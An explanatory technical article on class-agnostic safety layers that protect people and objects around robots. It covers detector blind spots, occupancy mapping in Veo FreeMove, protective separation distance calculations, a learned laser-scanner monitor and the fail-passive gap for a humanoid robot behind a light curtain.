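# Class-agnostic geometric safety layers: protecting people and things a robot does not recognize

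## What a safety layer can do without recognizing anything

A class-agnostic safety layer can slow, stop or change a robot's motion without any information about what kinds of object are around it. In machine vision, a "class" is a category such as person, cup or dog. A class-agnostic system treats every occupied volume, or every contact, alike. The light curtain is an old industrial example. A row of light beams crosses the opening of a machine, and the machine stops when anything, such as an arm or a falling box, interrupts a beam.

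Such layers matter more now because robots increasingly run on learned controllers, whose behavior around unfamiliar things is hard to predict. The most prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the network receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the robot's own position and a one-sentence instruction. It outputs a short sequence of small hand movements, each with a command for the gripper. VLAs do well on tasks close to their training data, and *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) distinguishes that success from the harder problem of handling unseen objects, instructions and scenes.

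### Controllers with a vocabulary

Suppose a home robot carries a tray down a hallway where somebody has left a folded pushchair. The robot's object detector, the program that draws labeled boxes around things in the camera image, was trained on thousands of pictures, none of which showed a folded pushchair. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible errors: the detector may give the object one of the labels it has, or it may draw no box at all. Training produces both errors. A detector learns to locate the listed categories and treat everything else as background, and a confidence threshold then discards weak candidates. If the detector labels the pushchair "bicycle", the robot will probably still steer around it. If it draws no box, the motion planner treats the hallway as empty and takes no evasive action. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes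 the same danger for road vehicles.

Missing boxes are the more common error. Montoya and colleagues sorted unknown objects by how similar they were to the training categories, then ran several detectors on them with standard add-on methods for flagging unknowns. The detectors correctly identified about 14 percent of the unknown objects that resembled a known category, as a fox resembles a dog. For the least similar objects, they identified between 3 and 9 percent, depending on the method.

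A written safety rule has the same weakness. "Stay half a meter away from people, pets and glassware" protects only what it names. Both the detector and the rule have a closed-world vocabulary, a fixed set of object and situation types that the system can represent. The system ignores or mislabels anything else. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi accident in San Francisco in which the perception software misclassified the situation, and the car began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging a pedestrian. A rule that kept the car still after any contact would not have required the software to classify the situation.

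Open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever words the user types, still need a list of candidate categories at the moment of use, as *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) notes. They compare each image region with that list, so an object missing from it often gets the label of something on it. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these detectors. With the confidence threshold set low enough to keep 95 percent of the correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct. Lengthening the list made accuracy worse.

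Detection also depends on the wording of the prompt. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors with different wordings for the same thing, and the gap between the best and worst equivalent wording ranged from 5 to 30 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. In one image, a detector proposed the same box around a person for the prompts "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for the first and 0.087 for the second. With a threshold of 0.10, it detected the person only when prompted with "person". A household rule about "strollers" could likewise miss a pushchair because of the wording.

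VLAs have a wide vocabulary but no word list that anyone could inspect. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot moved toward sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck on command, although its robot training data included none of them. But *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that a VLA may identify a new object correctly and still fail because the surroundings, the phrasing or the physics of the interaction differ from its training. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a current VLA, π0.5, completed between 11 and 16 percent of its attempts on three tasks with unseen objects or clutter when trained only on successful examples, and between 41 and 55 percent after training on corrected failures as well. These figures do not directly measure injuries, since a robot can fail a task without hurting anyone, but they suggest that nobody can say in advance which situations a VLA can handle.

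### What there is to measure

A layer that ignores categories has five kinds of quantity to work with: distance, speed, force or energy, contact, and occupied space.

Laser scanners measure distance by timing reflected light, and depth cameras estimate the range of every pixel. Light curtains detect only whether something is crossing a plane. Encoders in the joints measure the robot's own speed, and successive distance readings give the speed of anything approaching. Torque sensors in the joints measure force, or the control software estimates it from motor current. Kinetic energy can be calculated from speed and moving mass. A pressure-sensitive skin, a bumper switch, or a sudden joint torque not explained by the commanded motion can reveal contact.

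Detecting occupied space takes more processing. A depth camera or laser scanner produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces it can reach. Software sorts these points into an occupancy map, a 3D grid that records which cells are occupied, which are free and, in some systems, which are unknown. The folded pushchair becomes a column of occupied cells about a meter tall, which the map does not distinguish from a coat stand. The sensor cannot measure the cells behind it. If the layer counts unknown cells as occupied, the robot may stop at a blind corner. If it counts them as free, it will not protect a child crouching behind the pushchair until a sensor can see the child.

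A robot that measures distance and occupied space can act before it touches anything. Force and contact sensing help only after contact, but they work in the dark and behind obstructions, which is a good reason to have both.

### Between the controller and the motors

A safety layer is any mechanism, separate from the main controller, that can slow, stop or change the robot's motion. It checks each movement the controller proposes against its measurements before a command reaches the motors. The simplest layers can only stop the robot. A safety filter can also replace the commanded motion with the nearest one that satisfies its constraints. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes an ideal version that changes a command only when it would take the robot out of the set of states from which it can remain safe. Many filters compute the correction with a control barrier function,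 which is positive in safe states.

A robot can be unsafe before it hits anything. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A layer that measures only distance would treat the drone as safe, so a useful layer nearly always combines distance with speed and some knowledge of how quickly the machine can brake.

The layer also has to run faster than the controller above it. *VLPSA* (2026), a filter for a robot arm controlled by a VLA, queries the VLA ten times a second for a batch of 16 actions, rebuilds the occupancy map 40 times a second and runs the filter 150 times a second. At that map rate, an obstacle moving at one meter per second can be 2.5 centimeters from its recorded position even before any processing delay, and a faster obstacle can be farther off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a feasible corrective motion must exist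 and that the layer needs a fallback for when the calculation finds none. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the fallback is an emergency stop.

### Safety-rated hardware

To factory inspectors, a robot that stops reliably in a laboratory does not yet have a safety function. The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades the safety functions of machinery in performance levels from a to e (the highest). *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes into the grade: how much redundancy the circuit has, how long its parts run on average before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures the self-checks catch, and how well the design resists causes that would disable both channels at once. These factors give a probability of dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for level d. The paper cites a Siemens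 reference design whose fail-safe controller, with its input and output modules, has a probability of five in a billion. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires level d for industrial robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The standard accepts level b for a class of small robots whose arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimeters a second.

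In practice, redundancy means that two channels read the same beam or button and the machine stops if they disagree. An engineer can list the parts of such a circuit, look up their failure rates and calculate how likely the circuit is to fail. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because its errors come from its inputs and not from wear. Research on self-driving cars has therefore long placed a simple, checkable program beneath a learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric detector that finds obstacles in LiDAR (laser ranging) points without classifying them. Geometric analysis guarantees that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.1 meters for b, the guarantee would cover a pushchair lying flat and 15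 centimeters high only within 2.5 meters, so the vehicle would have to go slowly enough to stop in that space. The guarantee is limited, but anyone can check it. The learned detector has no such guarantee, and Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards prohibit the safety layer from relying on unverifiable learned outputs.

A safety layer does not qualify for a rating just because it is class-agnostic. Ding and colleagues put a LiDAR-based obstacle stop on their humanoid but left it out of the certified argument because they had not established its performance level or independence. Even a high rating covers only whether the function works when something triggers it, so a light curtain rated at performance level e does not protect a person who is already standing inside the cell.

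### How much of a hedge

Let p be the probability that recognition fails in an encounter where the failure would lead to harm if nothing intervened. Let m be the fraction of those failures that the safety layer also misses, either because its equipment is broken or because working equipment registers nothing. The unprotected share of encounters is then p × m. The hedge is 1 − m, the share of recognition failures that the layer makes harmless.

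In a hypothetical example, a home robot has 10,000 such encounters and recognition fails in 2 percent of them, so p is 0.02 and there are 200 failures. With a hedge of 95 percent, the layer misses 5 percent of these failures and leaves 10 people or objects unprotected, or one in every thousand encounters.

The multiplication is always valid, but it is tempting to fill in m with the layer's average miss rate, and this is wrong whenever the two systems tend to fail together. Let the detector and the safety layer use the same camera, and let glare blind it in 100 of the 10,000 encounters, so that both fail in all of those. Recognition still fails 200 times in total. The other 100 failures have unrelated causes, and the layer misses 5 of them as before. That makes 105 unprotected encounters where there were 10, and m has gone from 0.05 to 0.525. Averaged over all 10,000 encounters the layer's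 miss rate has hardly moved, from 5 to just under 6 percent, so a test of the layer on its own would barely register the change. In general, if a shared cause disables both systems in a fraction q of encounters and the layer otherwise misses a fraction m₀,

m = q/p + (1 − q/p) × m₀.

Perfecting the layer in every other respect would still leave m at q/p, which is one half in this example.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, points out that even a small shared cause can dominate the chance that two protection barriers at the Large Hadron Collider fail together. The standard calculation that Ding and colleagues follow sets the common-cause factor of a redundant pair at a conservative 10 percent. In one set of simulations, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a car's driving policy, including its safety monitors,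 a failure rate of one in a thousand when perception has already failed and one in 100,000 or one in a million when it has not. These rates are modeling choices, not measurements, but they correctly make the policy's chance of failing depend on whether perception has failed.

Separate sensors help less than one would hope. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen frames and calibration errors that corrupt the data before the software combines it, while each sensor still appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that using sensors with different physical principles reduces shared causes of failure but does not eliminate them.

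Shared assumptions can also make systems fail together, even when the systems share no hardware. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. Among the 24 versions that ever failed, simultaneous failures were significantly more frequent than independence would predict. People with similar training misread a specification in similar ways. In the hallway example, the designers of the detector and of the occupancy map may both have assumed that obstacles stand up from the floor. The detector's training pictures would then show no pushchair lying flat, and the map would discard the lowest few centimeters so that the floor does not count as an obstacle.

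Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer can use a learned function, such as lane detection, and keep its guarantee against failures of the detector it backs up, as long as the function is independent of that detector. If the function feeds the detector, one fault can affect both the detector and the safety layer. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles do not move and that no sensor fails, although the learned driving model and the safety layer both use LiDAR.

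How well a particular robot's safety layer can protect things it does not recognize depends on what the layer measures, what its designers assumed, and what information about kinds of object it still needs. The layer cannot respond to what its sensors miss, such as a glass door that a laser passes through. Assumptions about how fast people walk or how much force they can bear are easy to overlook because they are built into thresholds that look like physical facts. The task itself usually requires some information about kinds of object. A robot that treats every occupied cell as an obstacle can never pick up a cup, so *VLPSA* uses a conventional object detector to mark the object to grasp, and the software then clears it from the map. If the detector marks the wrong object, the filter no longer protects that object.

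## Keeping distance in a factory cell: Veo FreeMove

Factories usually keep a large robot arm in a cage. Opening the door trips an electrical circuit that stops the machine, and the door is far enough away that nobody can reach the arm while it is still moving. But a cage rules out any job that needs both the robot's strength and a person's dexterity. *Ensuring safe operation of industrial machinery* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of installing a car's dashboard, which is heavy and awkward for a person to move but has connectors and fasteners that need human hands.

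Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) lets a factory remove the cage around a robot. The robot runs fast while people are far away, slows as they approach, and must stop before anyone can touch it. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Veo Robotics co-founder Clara Vu explains the premise that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. This premise suits an arm bolted to the floor better than a robot that falls over when its motors stop.

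A flat laser scanner near the floor can do a crude version of this. It detects legs but not arms, so it must stop the robot for anyone close enough to lean in and touch it. Veo's FreeMove measures the whole volume, so it can let the robot run until the person reaches toward it. The company's patents describe the method in detail, but they cover many possible variants, so a feature in a patent was not necessarily in the product. Before Veo existed, Anderson-Sprecher set out in a 2011 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University to keep robots from colliding with "people or any other unexpected objects".

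### Empty, occupied or unknown

FreeMove uses time-of-flight cameras, which send out infrared light and time its return at every pixel. Installers mount up to eight cameras high around the robot, with overlapping views. The software aligns their images, rechecks the alignment as the robot works, and can halt the robot if someone has knocked a camera out of place.

The combined measurements fill an occupancy map made of cubes called voxels, each about 5 centimeters on a side. According to *Dynamically determining workspace safe zones with speed and separation monitoring* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2021), the voxels between a camera and the first surface along a line of sight are empty, and the voxel at the surface is occupied. That camera cannot classify voxels behind the surface, though another camera may have a clear view of them. A stricter variant counts a voxel as empty only when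 two cameras register it as empty.

Dark fabric may reflect too little infrared light for a camera to register, and many depth sensors then give the same reading as for open air, so a worker in black overalls could disappear from the map. Vu and colleagues therefore count a voxel as empty only if the camera detects something farther along the same line. Installers tilt the cameras downward so that the floor normally provides this background. A worker in black blocks part of the floor without returning a signal, and the software marks the space as unknown.

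This rule does not help with glass. If a camera detects the floor through a glass panel, the same logic would classify the panel's voxels as empty.

Conventional safety scanners are instead rated to detect dark surfaces down to a minimum reflectivity. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists detection of objects that reflect at least 1.8 percent of the light, move no faster than 1.6 meters per second and measure at least 20 to 150 millimeters across, depending on the setting. Such a scanner has no object categories, but it may still miss objects that are too small, too dark or too fast.

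Treating all unknown space as occupied is the simplest safe policy, but people and robot arms block some camera's view nearly all the time. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* that a robot that shut down whenever one sensor was partly blocked would be far less useful as a collaborator.

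Vu and colleagues soften the policy with a category called "potentially occupied". Unknown space becomes potentially occupied when it touches an entrance to the robot's area, an occupied voxel, or other potentially occupied space. The potentially occupied region spreads through unknown space at the speed of a moving person, and the software treats it as occupied. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Can Vision and Artificial Intelligence Make Every Robot Collaborative*, FreeMove assumes a speed of 2 meters per second and updates its map 30 times a second. The region therefore grows by about 7 centimeters per update. If a worker steps behind a cabinet, a hidden space 2 meters long becomes potentially occupied within a second and stays so until a camera confirms that it is empty. A hidden corner that adjoins an entrance and that no camera covers would count as occupied permanently, so the installer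 has to add a camera or fence the corner off.

With this refinement, hidden space that nobody could have reached no longer stops the robot, so the software needs a reliable starting point. The patent describes a startup period when nothing is assumed to be intruding and the software records whatever is there as background. The software would treat anyone standing motionless in the area during startup as background until they moved. To prevent this, someone has to check the area first.

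### What could be a person

Up to this point, the system does not need object categories. But the robot's own arm and the part it is working on also fill voxels. If the software treated them as intruders, the robot could never move, so the software must recognize them.

The software uses the reported joint angles and a 3D model of each arm segment to work out which voxels the arm occupies, then deletes them. It does not have to assume the angles are correct, because if they are wrong, some of the arm's real surface falls outside the model and shows up as a foreign object right beside the robot, which triggers a stop.

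The workpiece, the part being worked on, is harder to identify. In one variant, engineers supply a model of it, and only objects that closely match the model count as workpieces. The software treats everything else as human. In another, only objects that enter at a particular place, such as a conveyor belt, can count as workpieces. According to the patent, people may be forbidden from entering the same way, for instance by sitting on the conveyor.

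FreeMove's vocabulary is closed-world, but its default is the opposite of that of the object detectors described earlier. FreeMove would treat the folded pushchair as a person and stop the robot. Stopping for an unfamiliar object loses production time, while the dangerous error is mistaking a person, or part of one, for a workpiece.

How likely that is depends on how the matching works. The patents allow neural networks, and suggest tuning them so that they mistake workpieces for people rather than the reverse. They also suggest running several networks and treating an object as human if any of them identifies it as human. Patrick Sobalvarro, another Veo co-founder, told Modern Machine Shop that FreeMove itself uses no machine learning, because even a very good model might fail once in 10,000 times. At 30 updates a second, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per update would mean about 11 failures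 for every hour a person is present.

The software also groups neighboring voxels into clusters and can discard those "too small to possibly contain a person", which removes much of the clutter that hidden space creates. Sobalvarro gave the threshold as a little larger than a loaf of bread. A loaf measuring 25 by 10 by 10 centimeters would fill 20 voxels of 5 centimeters. Demaitre (2021), in *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*, quotes Sobalvarro as saying that light curtains, unlike FreeMove, cannot distinguish a person from a piece of paper, a loose cable or a bird.

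A hand normally stays above the size threshold because it belongs to the same cluster as the rest of the body. A black sleeve makes this harder, because the camera might detect the worker's hand and face but nothing in between. Under the patent's rules, the sleeve is unknown space touching occupied space, so it is treated as potentially occupied and connects the hand to the body. In a two-state map, the hand would be a separate cluster small enough to discard.

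The rule is reasonable in a factory, where the only living things to protect are adults, but it would not protect a kitten, which is smaller than a loaf of bread.

Workers can also change what the software treats as human. In the patent's design, a worker can use a screen to mark a stack of boxes left near the robot as safe. The robot still avoids hitting the stack, but the software no longer allows for it moving toward the robot as a person might. If the software loses track of which object is the workpiece, the robot goes to a safe state until a person confirms from a safe spot that nothing foreign is present. Both features depend on workers answering correctly, even when they are in a hurry.

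### Forecasting, stopping and restarting

Once the software has identified everything that could be a person, it predicts where the robot and the person could move next. It can consider every position the arm could reach within the reaction time, given its joint positions and speeds. It also expands the region the person occupies, based on how fast people can move. This region grows quickly because the person's intentions are unknown. Pereira and Althoff, in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, identify this as the main obstacle to computing a tight forecast in real time.

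The simplest response is a set of nested zones, with full speed in the outermost, reduced speed closer in, and a stop in the innermost. The patent also describes varying the maximum speed more smoothly, in proportion to the distance or, better, to its square root, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The limit can also depend on the shortest possible time to a collision, which lets the robot move away from a person faster than it moves toward one.

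The robot stops when a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. It can restart once the person has stepped back beyond that distance, according to *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* (Crowe, 2024).

### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance between a person and a robot at which the robot can still stop in time. The calculation assumes the worst case from the moment the person reaches that distance.

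For a short reaction time tᵣ, nothing changes. The sensor has to take its next measurement, the software has to process it, and the stop command has to reach the brakes. The robot keeps moving toward the person at speed vᵣ and covers vᵣ × tᵣ. Then it brakes with constant deceleration a, which takes tₛ = vᵣ / a and covers another vᵣ² / (2a). The person walks toward the robot at speed vₕ the whole time and covers vₕ × (tᵣ + tₛ). Two allowances complete the sum. C covers the part of the body that can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. So

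S = vₕ × (tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ × tᵣ + vᵣ² / (2a) + C + Z.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with the two allowances combined, and sets vₕ to 1.6 meters per second, the walking speed in the ISO 13855 standard. That speed describes a particular range of people and movements.

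Take a robot moving at 1.0 meter per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.0 meters per second squared. It needs 0.5 seconds to brake, so the person has 0.7 seconds to walk and covers 1.12 meters. The robot covers 0.20 meters before braking and 0.25 meters while braking. With 0.33 meters for the two allowances together,

S = 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 meters.

The person's walking accounts for well over half of this distance. The formula needs no information about what is approaching, but its largest term is based on human walking speed. At the 2 meters per second that Veo assumes, the distance would be 2.18 meters.

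A 3D system gains most over a flat scanner in the intrusion allowance C. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives C for a horizontal scanning plane as 1,200 millimeters minus 0.4 times the height of the plane, with a minimum of 850 millimeters. For a plane 300 millimeters above the floor, C is 1.08 meters. The allowance is this large because someone whose shins the scanner has just detected may already have an arm stretched out ahead. In the example, this would raise S to at least 2.65 meters before allowing for measurement error.

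### When the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes

The deceleration a varies even for a single robot. Wartenberg, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe operation of machinery using potential occupancy envelopes*, a later Veo patent, that stopping distance depends on the robot's speed, load and pose, and that distances of many meters are not unusual. Manufacturers publish stopping curves, but these are often sparse, tend to reflect particular loads, and do not normally show the arm's position when the stop began. Worn brakes would add to the uncertainty.

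Suppose the system keeps using 1.90 meters while the real deceleration is lower, and everything else stays as in the example:

| Actual deceleration | Time to brake | Person's travel | Braking distance | Distance needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 0.50 s | 1.12 m | 0.25 m | 1.90 m | none |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.67 s | 1.39 m | 0.33 m | 2.25 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.00 s | 1.92 m | 0.50 m | 2.95 m | 1.05 m |

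Weaker brakes increase the distance needed between robot and person, because the robot travels farther before it stops and the person has more time to walk toward it. If the robot loses a quarter of its deceleration, the separation distance falls short by slightly more than the full 0.33 meters of allowances, which were meant to cover other errors.

At half the deceleration, the robot is still moving at 0.4 meters per second when it hits the person, 0.8 seconds after the person crosses the 1.90-meter line. This assumes that the two move straight toward each other, the measured positions are exact and the person's arms are at their sides. With such brakes, the 1.90-meter distance would be valid only if the robot ran at no more than about 0.6 meters per second.

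Better perception cannot fix this. The patents describe software that compares the robot's actual motion with its expected motion and triggers an emergency stop if they differ. This would catch a controller that ignored a speed limit. But if the brakes are weak, the emergency stop may rely on those same brakes, so periodically measuring the stopping distance with the real load is better protection.

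### What the stops cost

The formula creates a trade-off that Bajrami and colleagues studied in two working factory cells. A large protective zone lets the robot move fast, but the robot stops whenever someone walks through the zone on their way elsewhere. A small zone reduces these stops but requires the robot to run slower or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people pass through, which nobody knows when the cell is being designed.

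The researchers installed a camera that tracked people over several shifts and distinguished those working at the robot from those passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements to count the stops each permissible zone size would have caused. In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 meters. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells.

Their camera uses a learned model to locate people, but it only recommends changes to the zone, and a safety engineer reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it. A model error makes the recommendation worse but doesn't affect the certified scanner. The companies were still reluctant to alter a safety setup that had already passed inspection, because any change required a new risk assessment.

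Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, went further and used learning in the safety function itself. Their company, Neuromeka, set up a two-armed robot on its electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea. Learned controllers inserted thin cables into circuit boards and guided a soldering iron, while programmed motions handled the rest. The robot worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors, and 322 of the 324 insertion-and-soldering operations succeeded.

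Workers came to the robot repeatedly to load parts and collect finished motors. A monitor using a laser scanner in one corner slowed the robot to 70 percent of its normal speed when something entered an outer zone and stopped it when something entered the inner one. To estimate the cost, the researchers recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and replayed the recordings under different safety rules:

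| Safety rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Fixed stop and slow-down zones | 9% |
| Stop zones that grow and shrink with the robot's speed | 11% |
| Stop at any laser return within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

Eleven percent of the robot's normal cycle of 159 seconds per motor is about 17 seconds. These are estimates from a small sample on one workbench, where the arms move within a compact area. The paper presents the speed-dependent zones mainly as a solution for larger robots, because a fixed zone around them would have to cover too much floor.

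The speed-dependent zones follow the separation formula, but with very favorable inputs. The assumed speed of the person, 2 meters per second, is cautious, but the robot's stopping time is only 0.01 seconds and its braking distance 5 millimeters. Under steady braking, those two values imply a starting speed of 1 meter per second and a deceleration of 100 meters per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, but the monitor updates only ten times a second, so if a person enters just after one measurement, the entire reaction time can pass before the next. For an arm moving at 1 meter per second, these inputs give a stop zone of 0.59 meters. With the brakes from the earlier example, the same formula gives 1.81 meters. The 11 percent would probably be higher with more conservative inputs.

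### A monitor that learned what to ignore

The Neuromeka monitor detects people with a neural network. The network takes in the laser points, sorted into 5-centimeter voxels, and the robot's joint positions, and estimates the probability that each voxel contains an obstacle. It is class-agnostic in the sense that it has no category for "person", but it learned what an obstacle looks like from examples, none of which included a person. In simulation, the obstacles were randomly sized boxes, 30 to 50 centimeters long and 3 to 35 centimeters in the other two dimensions. The real data were about seven and a half minutes of scans of the robot working alone, with every voxel labeled free of obstacles.

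Kim and colleagues added the real scans because a network trained only in simulation detected obstacles that were not there. The simulation had left out hanging cables, the robot's tubing and the motors in its gripper. Trained on the scans, the network learned to ignore these objects. It may also have learned to ignore a person's arm that looks like a cable, but nobody has measured how often that happens. The paper reports the time lost to stops but not the rate of missed people, and a monitor that misses people also loses less time to stops.

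This approach also handles uncertainty differently from FreeMove. A voxel counts as occupied only if the network's estimate exceeds 0.5, so an estimate of 0.4 counts as free. Where the robot or a worker blocks the scanner's view, the network infers what is probably there from its training, whereas FreeMove would mark the space as unknown.

This system also has a size rule, which stops the robot when more than 0.1 percent of the inner zone is occupied. Based on the dimensions in the paper, that zone contains 8,910 voxels, so nine occupied voxels, or about 1.1 liters, stop the robot. A hand alone might not fill nine voxels, but anyone reaching in from outside brings a forearm as well.

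The monitor has the advantage of sharing little with the controllers it supervises. The controllers use only color cameras and the monitor uses only the laser scanner, so glare that blinds the cameras does not affect the monitor. The arms also have their own collision detection and move slowly enough to limit the harm from a missed detection.

Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and the usual failure-rate calculation would not cover its neural network. One cautious arrangement would use the learned monitor to control when the robot slows down, where good performance saves the most time, and a conventional scanner that needs no training to trigger the final stop.

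### Certification and present status

In April 2021 the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove to performance level d, Category 3, under ISO 13849, as Demaitre reported. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the safety function. Accordingly, each sensor has two imagers that check each other pixel by pixel, and Veo Robotics describes a computer with two motherboards supervised by a separate safety processor. Sobalvarro said the certification work had taken four years and involved listing every electrical component and piece of software.

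The certificate covers Veo's part of the installation. Whoever sets up the robot still has to place the cameras, supply accurate stopping distances and define the workpieces, and an error in any of these can defeat a system that works as certified. Veo Robotics' *FreeMove® Advantages* cites the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 and the 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066, which predate the 2025 revision of ISO 10218.

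According to Veo Robotics' *FreeMove Specifications*, an eight-sensor system draws about 1,600 watts and its computer weighs 128 kilograms, though Veo later introduced a smaller one. The system also needs fixed cameras around the robot, which a robot that moves from room to room does not have.

In July 2024 Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots, bought nearly all of Veo's assets for $8.7 million. Veo had raised $57 million from investors. Symbotic (2024) said it would build FreeMove into its own warehouse system, and its announcement does not mention continued sales to other factories. In June 2026 another company, the Cincinnati startup Sensory Robotics, announced a certified system that also uses 3D time-of-flight sensing to slow and stop existing industrial robots, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026).

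## When stopping is not safe: a humanoid behind a light curtain

FreeMove and the Neuromeka monitor protect people by stopping the robot. This works because an arm bolted to the floor stays where it is once its brakes close, but a robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright. Ding and colleagues at Siemens put a humanoid behind an ordinary light curtain to find out how much of the usual safety argument would still hold.

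### The curtain

A light curtain responds to any interrupted beam, so if an object blocks infrared light, only its thickness matters. Each curtain has a detection capability d, the minimum thickness at which an object is certain to break a beam wherever it crosses. If d is 30 millimeters, a hand stops the machine. So does a kitten, unless it walks under the lowest beam, whereas FreeMove would discard a kitten as too small.

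A person who has stepped all the way through the curtain no longer blocks any beam, so the machine must not restart just because the beams are clear. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged this on a control panel.

### The fail-passive gap

In most machinery, a safety function ends by cutting the power. The Siemens reference design mentioned earlier does this with two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches. Either one can disconnect the motors, so the stop still works if the other sticks. The pair has a probability of dangerous failure of about 1.5 in a billion per hour. For the whole chain, from button to contactors, the probability is 7.35 in a billion per hour, well within performance level e.

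Safety engineers call a machine fail-passive if it stays safe without power or computation. A walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Its safe state is standing still, which lasts only as long as its sensors, motors and balance program keep working. The standards assume that switching a machine off makes it safe, but switching off a legged robot is itself a hazard. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

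The electrical standard EN 60204-1 allows gentler stops than an immediate power cut, which is Category 0. In a Category 1 stop, the motors keep power while the machine slows down and then lose it. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to Category 1, but it is closer to Category 2, in which the power stays on, because their robot needs power to keep standing.

### From the beam to the robot's feet

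The robot, a Unitree G1, carried one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor in a 3-by-1.5-meter space. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and the light curtain guarded the open side. A safety-rated controller read the curtain and an emergency-stop button, then sent the stop command wirelessly using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers, times and checks every message so that a missing one also triggers a stop. Software on the robot received the command and triggered the walking program to bring the robot to a balanced halt.

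| Stage | Time | Can established methods assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes it on | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | Yes |
| Robot's software reacts | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

The total is about 1.1 seconds with the slowest normal values, and only a tenth of a second comes from stages that engineers know how to certify. Ding and colleagues do not claim a rating even for those stages, because that would require failure data for the exact devices in the cell. Nobody has a failure rate, a figure for how many faults the self-checks catch, or an applicable standard for the last two rows.

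The software that receives the stop command runs on the same onboard computer as the balance program, and that computer is not safety-rated. If the computer crashes, the robot may both miss the command and lose its ability to stand.

In the trials reported so far, Ding and colleagues cut the communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill in all twelve trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, and none of the four methods shut down the robot's own computer. Their plan also includes trials in which someone breaks the beam while the robot walks or handles a cube, but they have left the reliability results from those trials, and stopping distances at different speeds, to a follow-up study.

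Losing communication is a realistic fault. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and would fall when it lost communication with that controller. Agility then moved a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller's safety functions are at performance level d. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

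### Where the curtain has to stand

The formula for placing a light curtain is a simpler relative of the separation formula used for FreeMove:

S = K × T + C.

S now runs from the curtain to the hazard, K is the same walking speed of 1,600 millimeters per second, and T is the total response time, including the stop itself. The intrusion allowance C is 8 × (d − 14) millimeters, which comes to 128 millimeters for a detection capability of 30. With the study's response time of 1.1 seconds,

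S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimeters.

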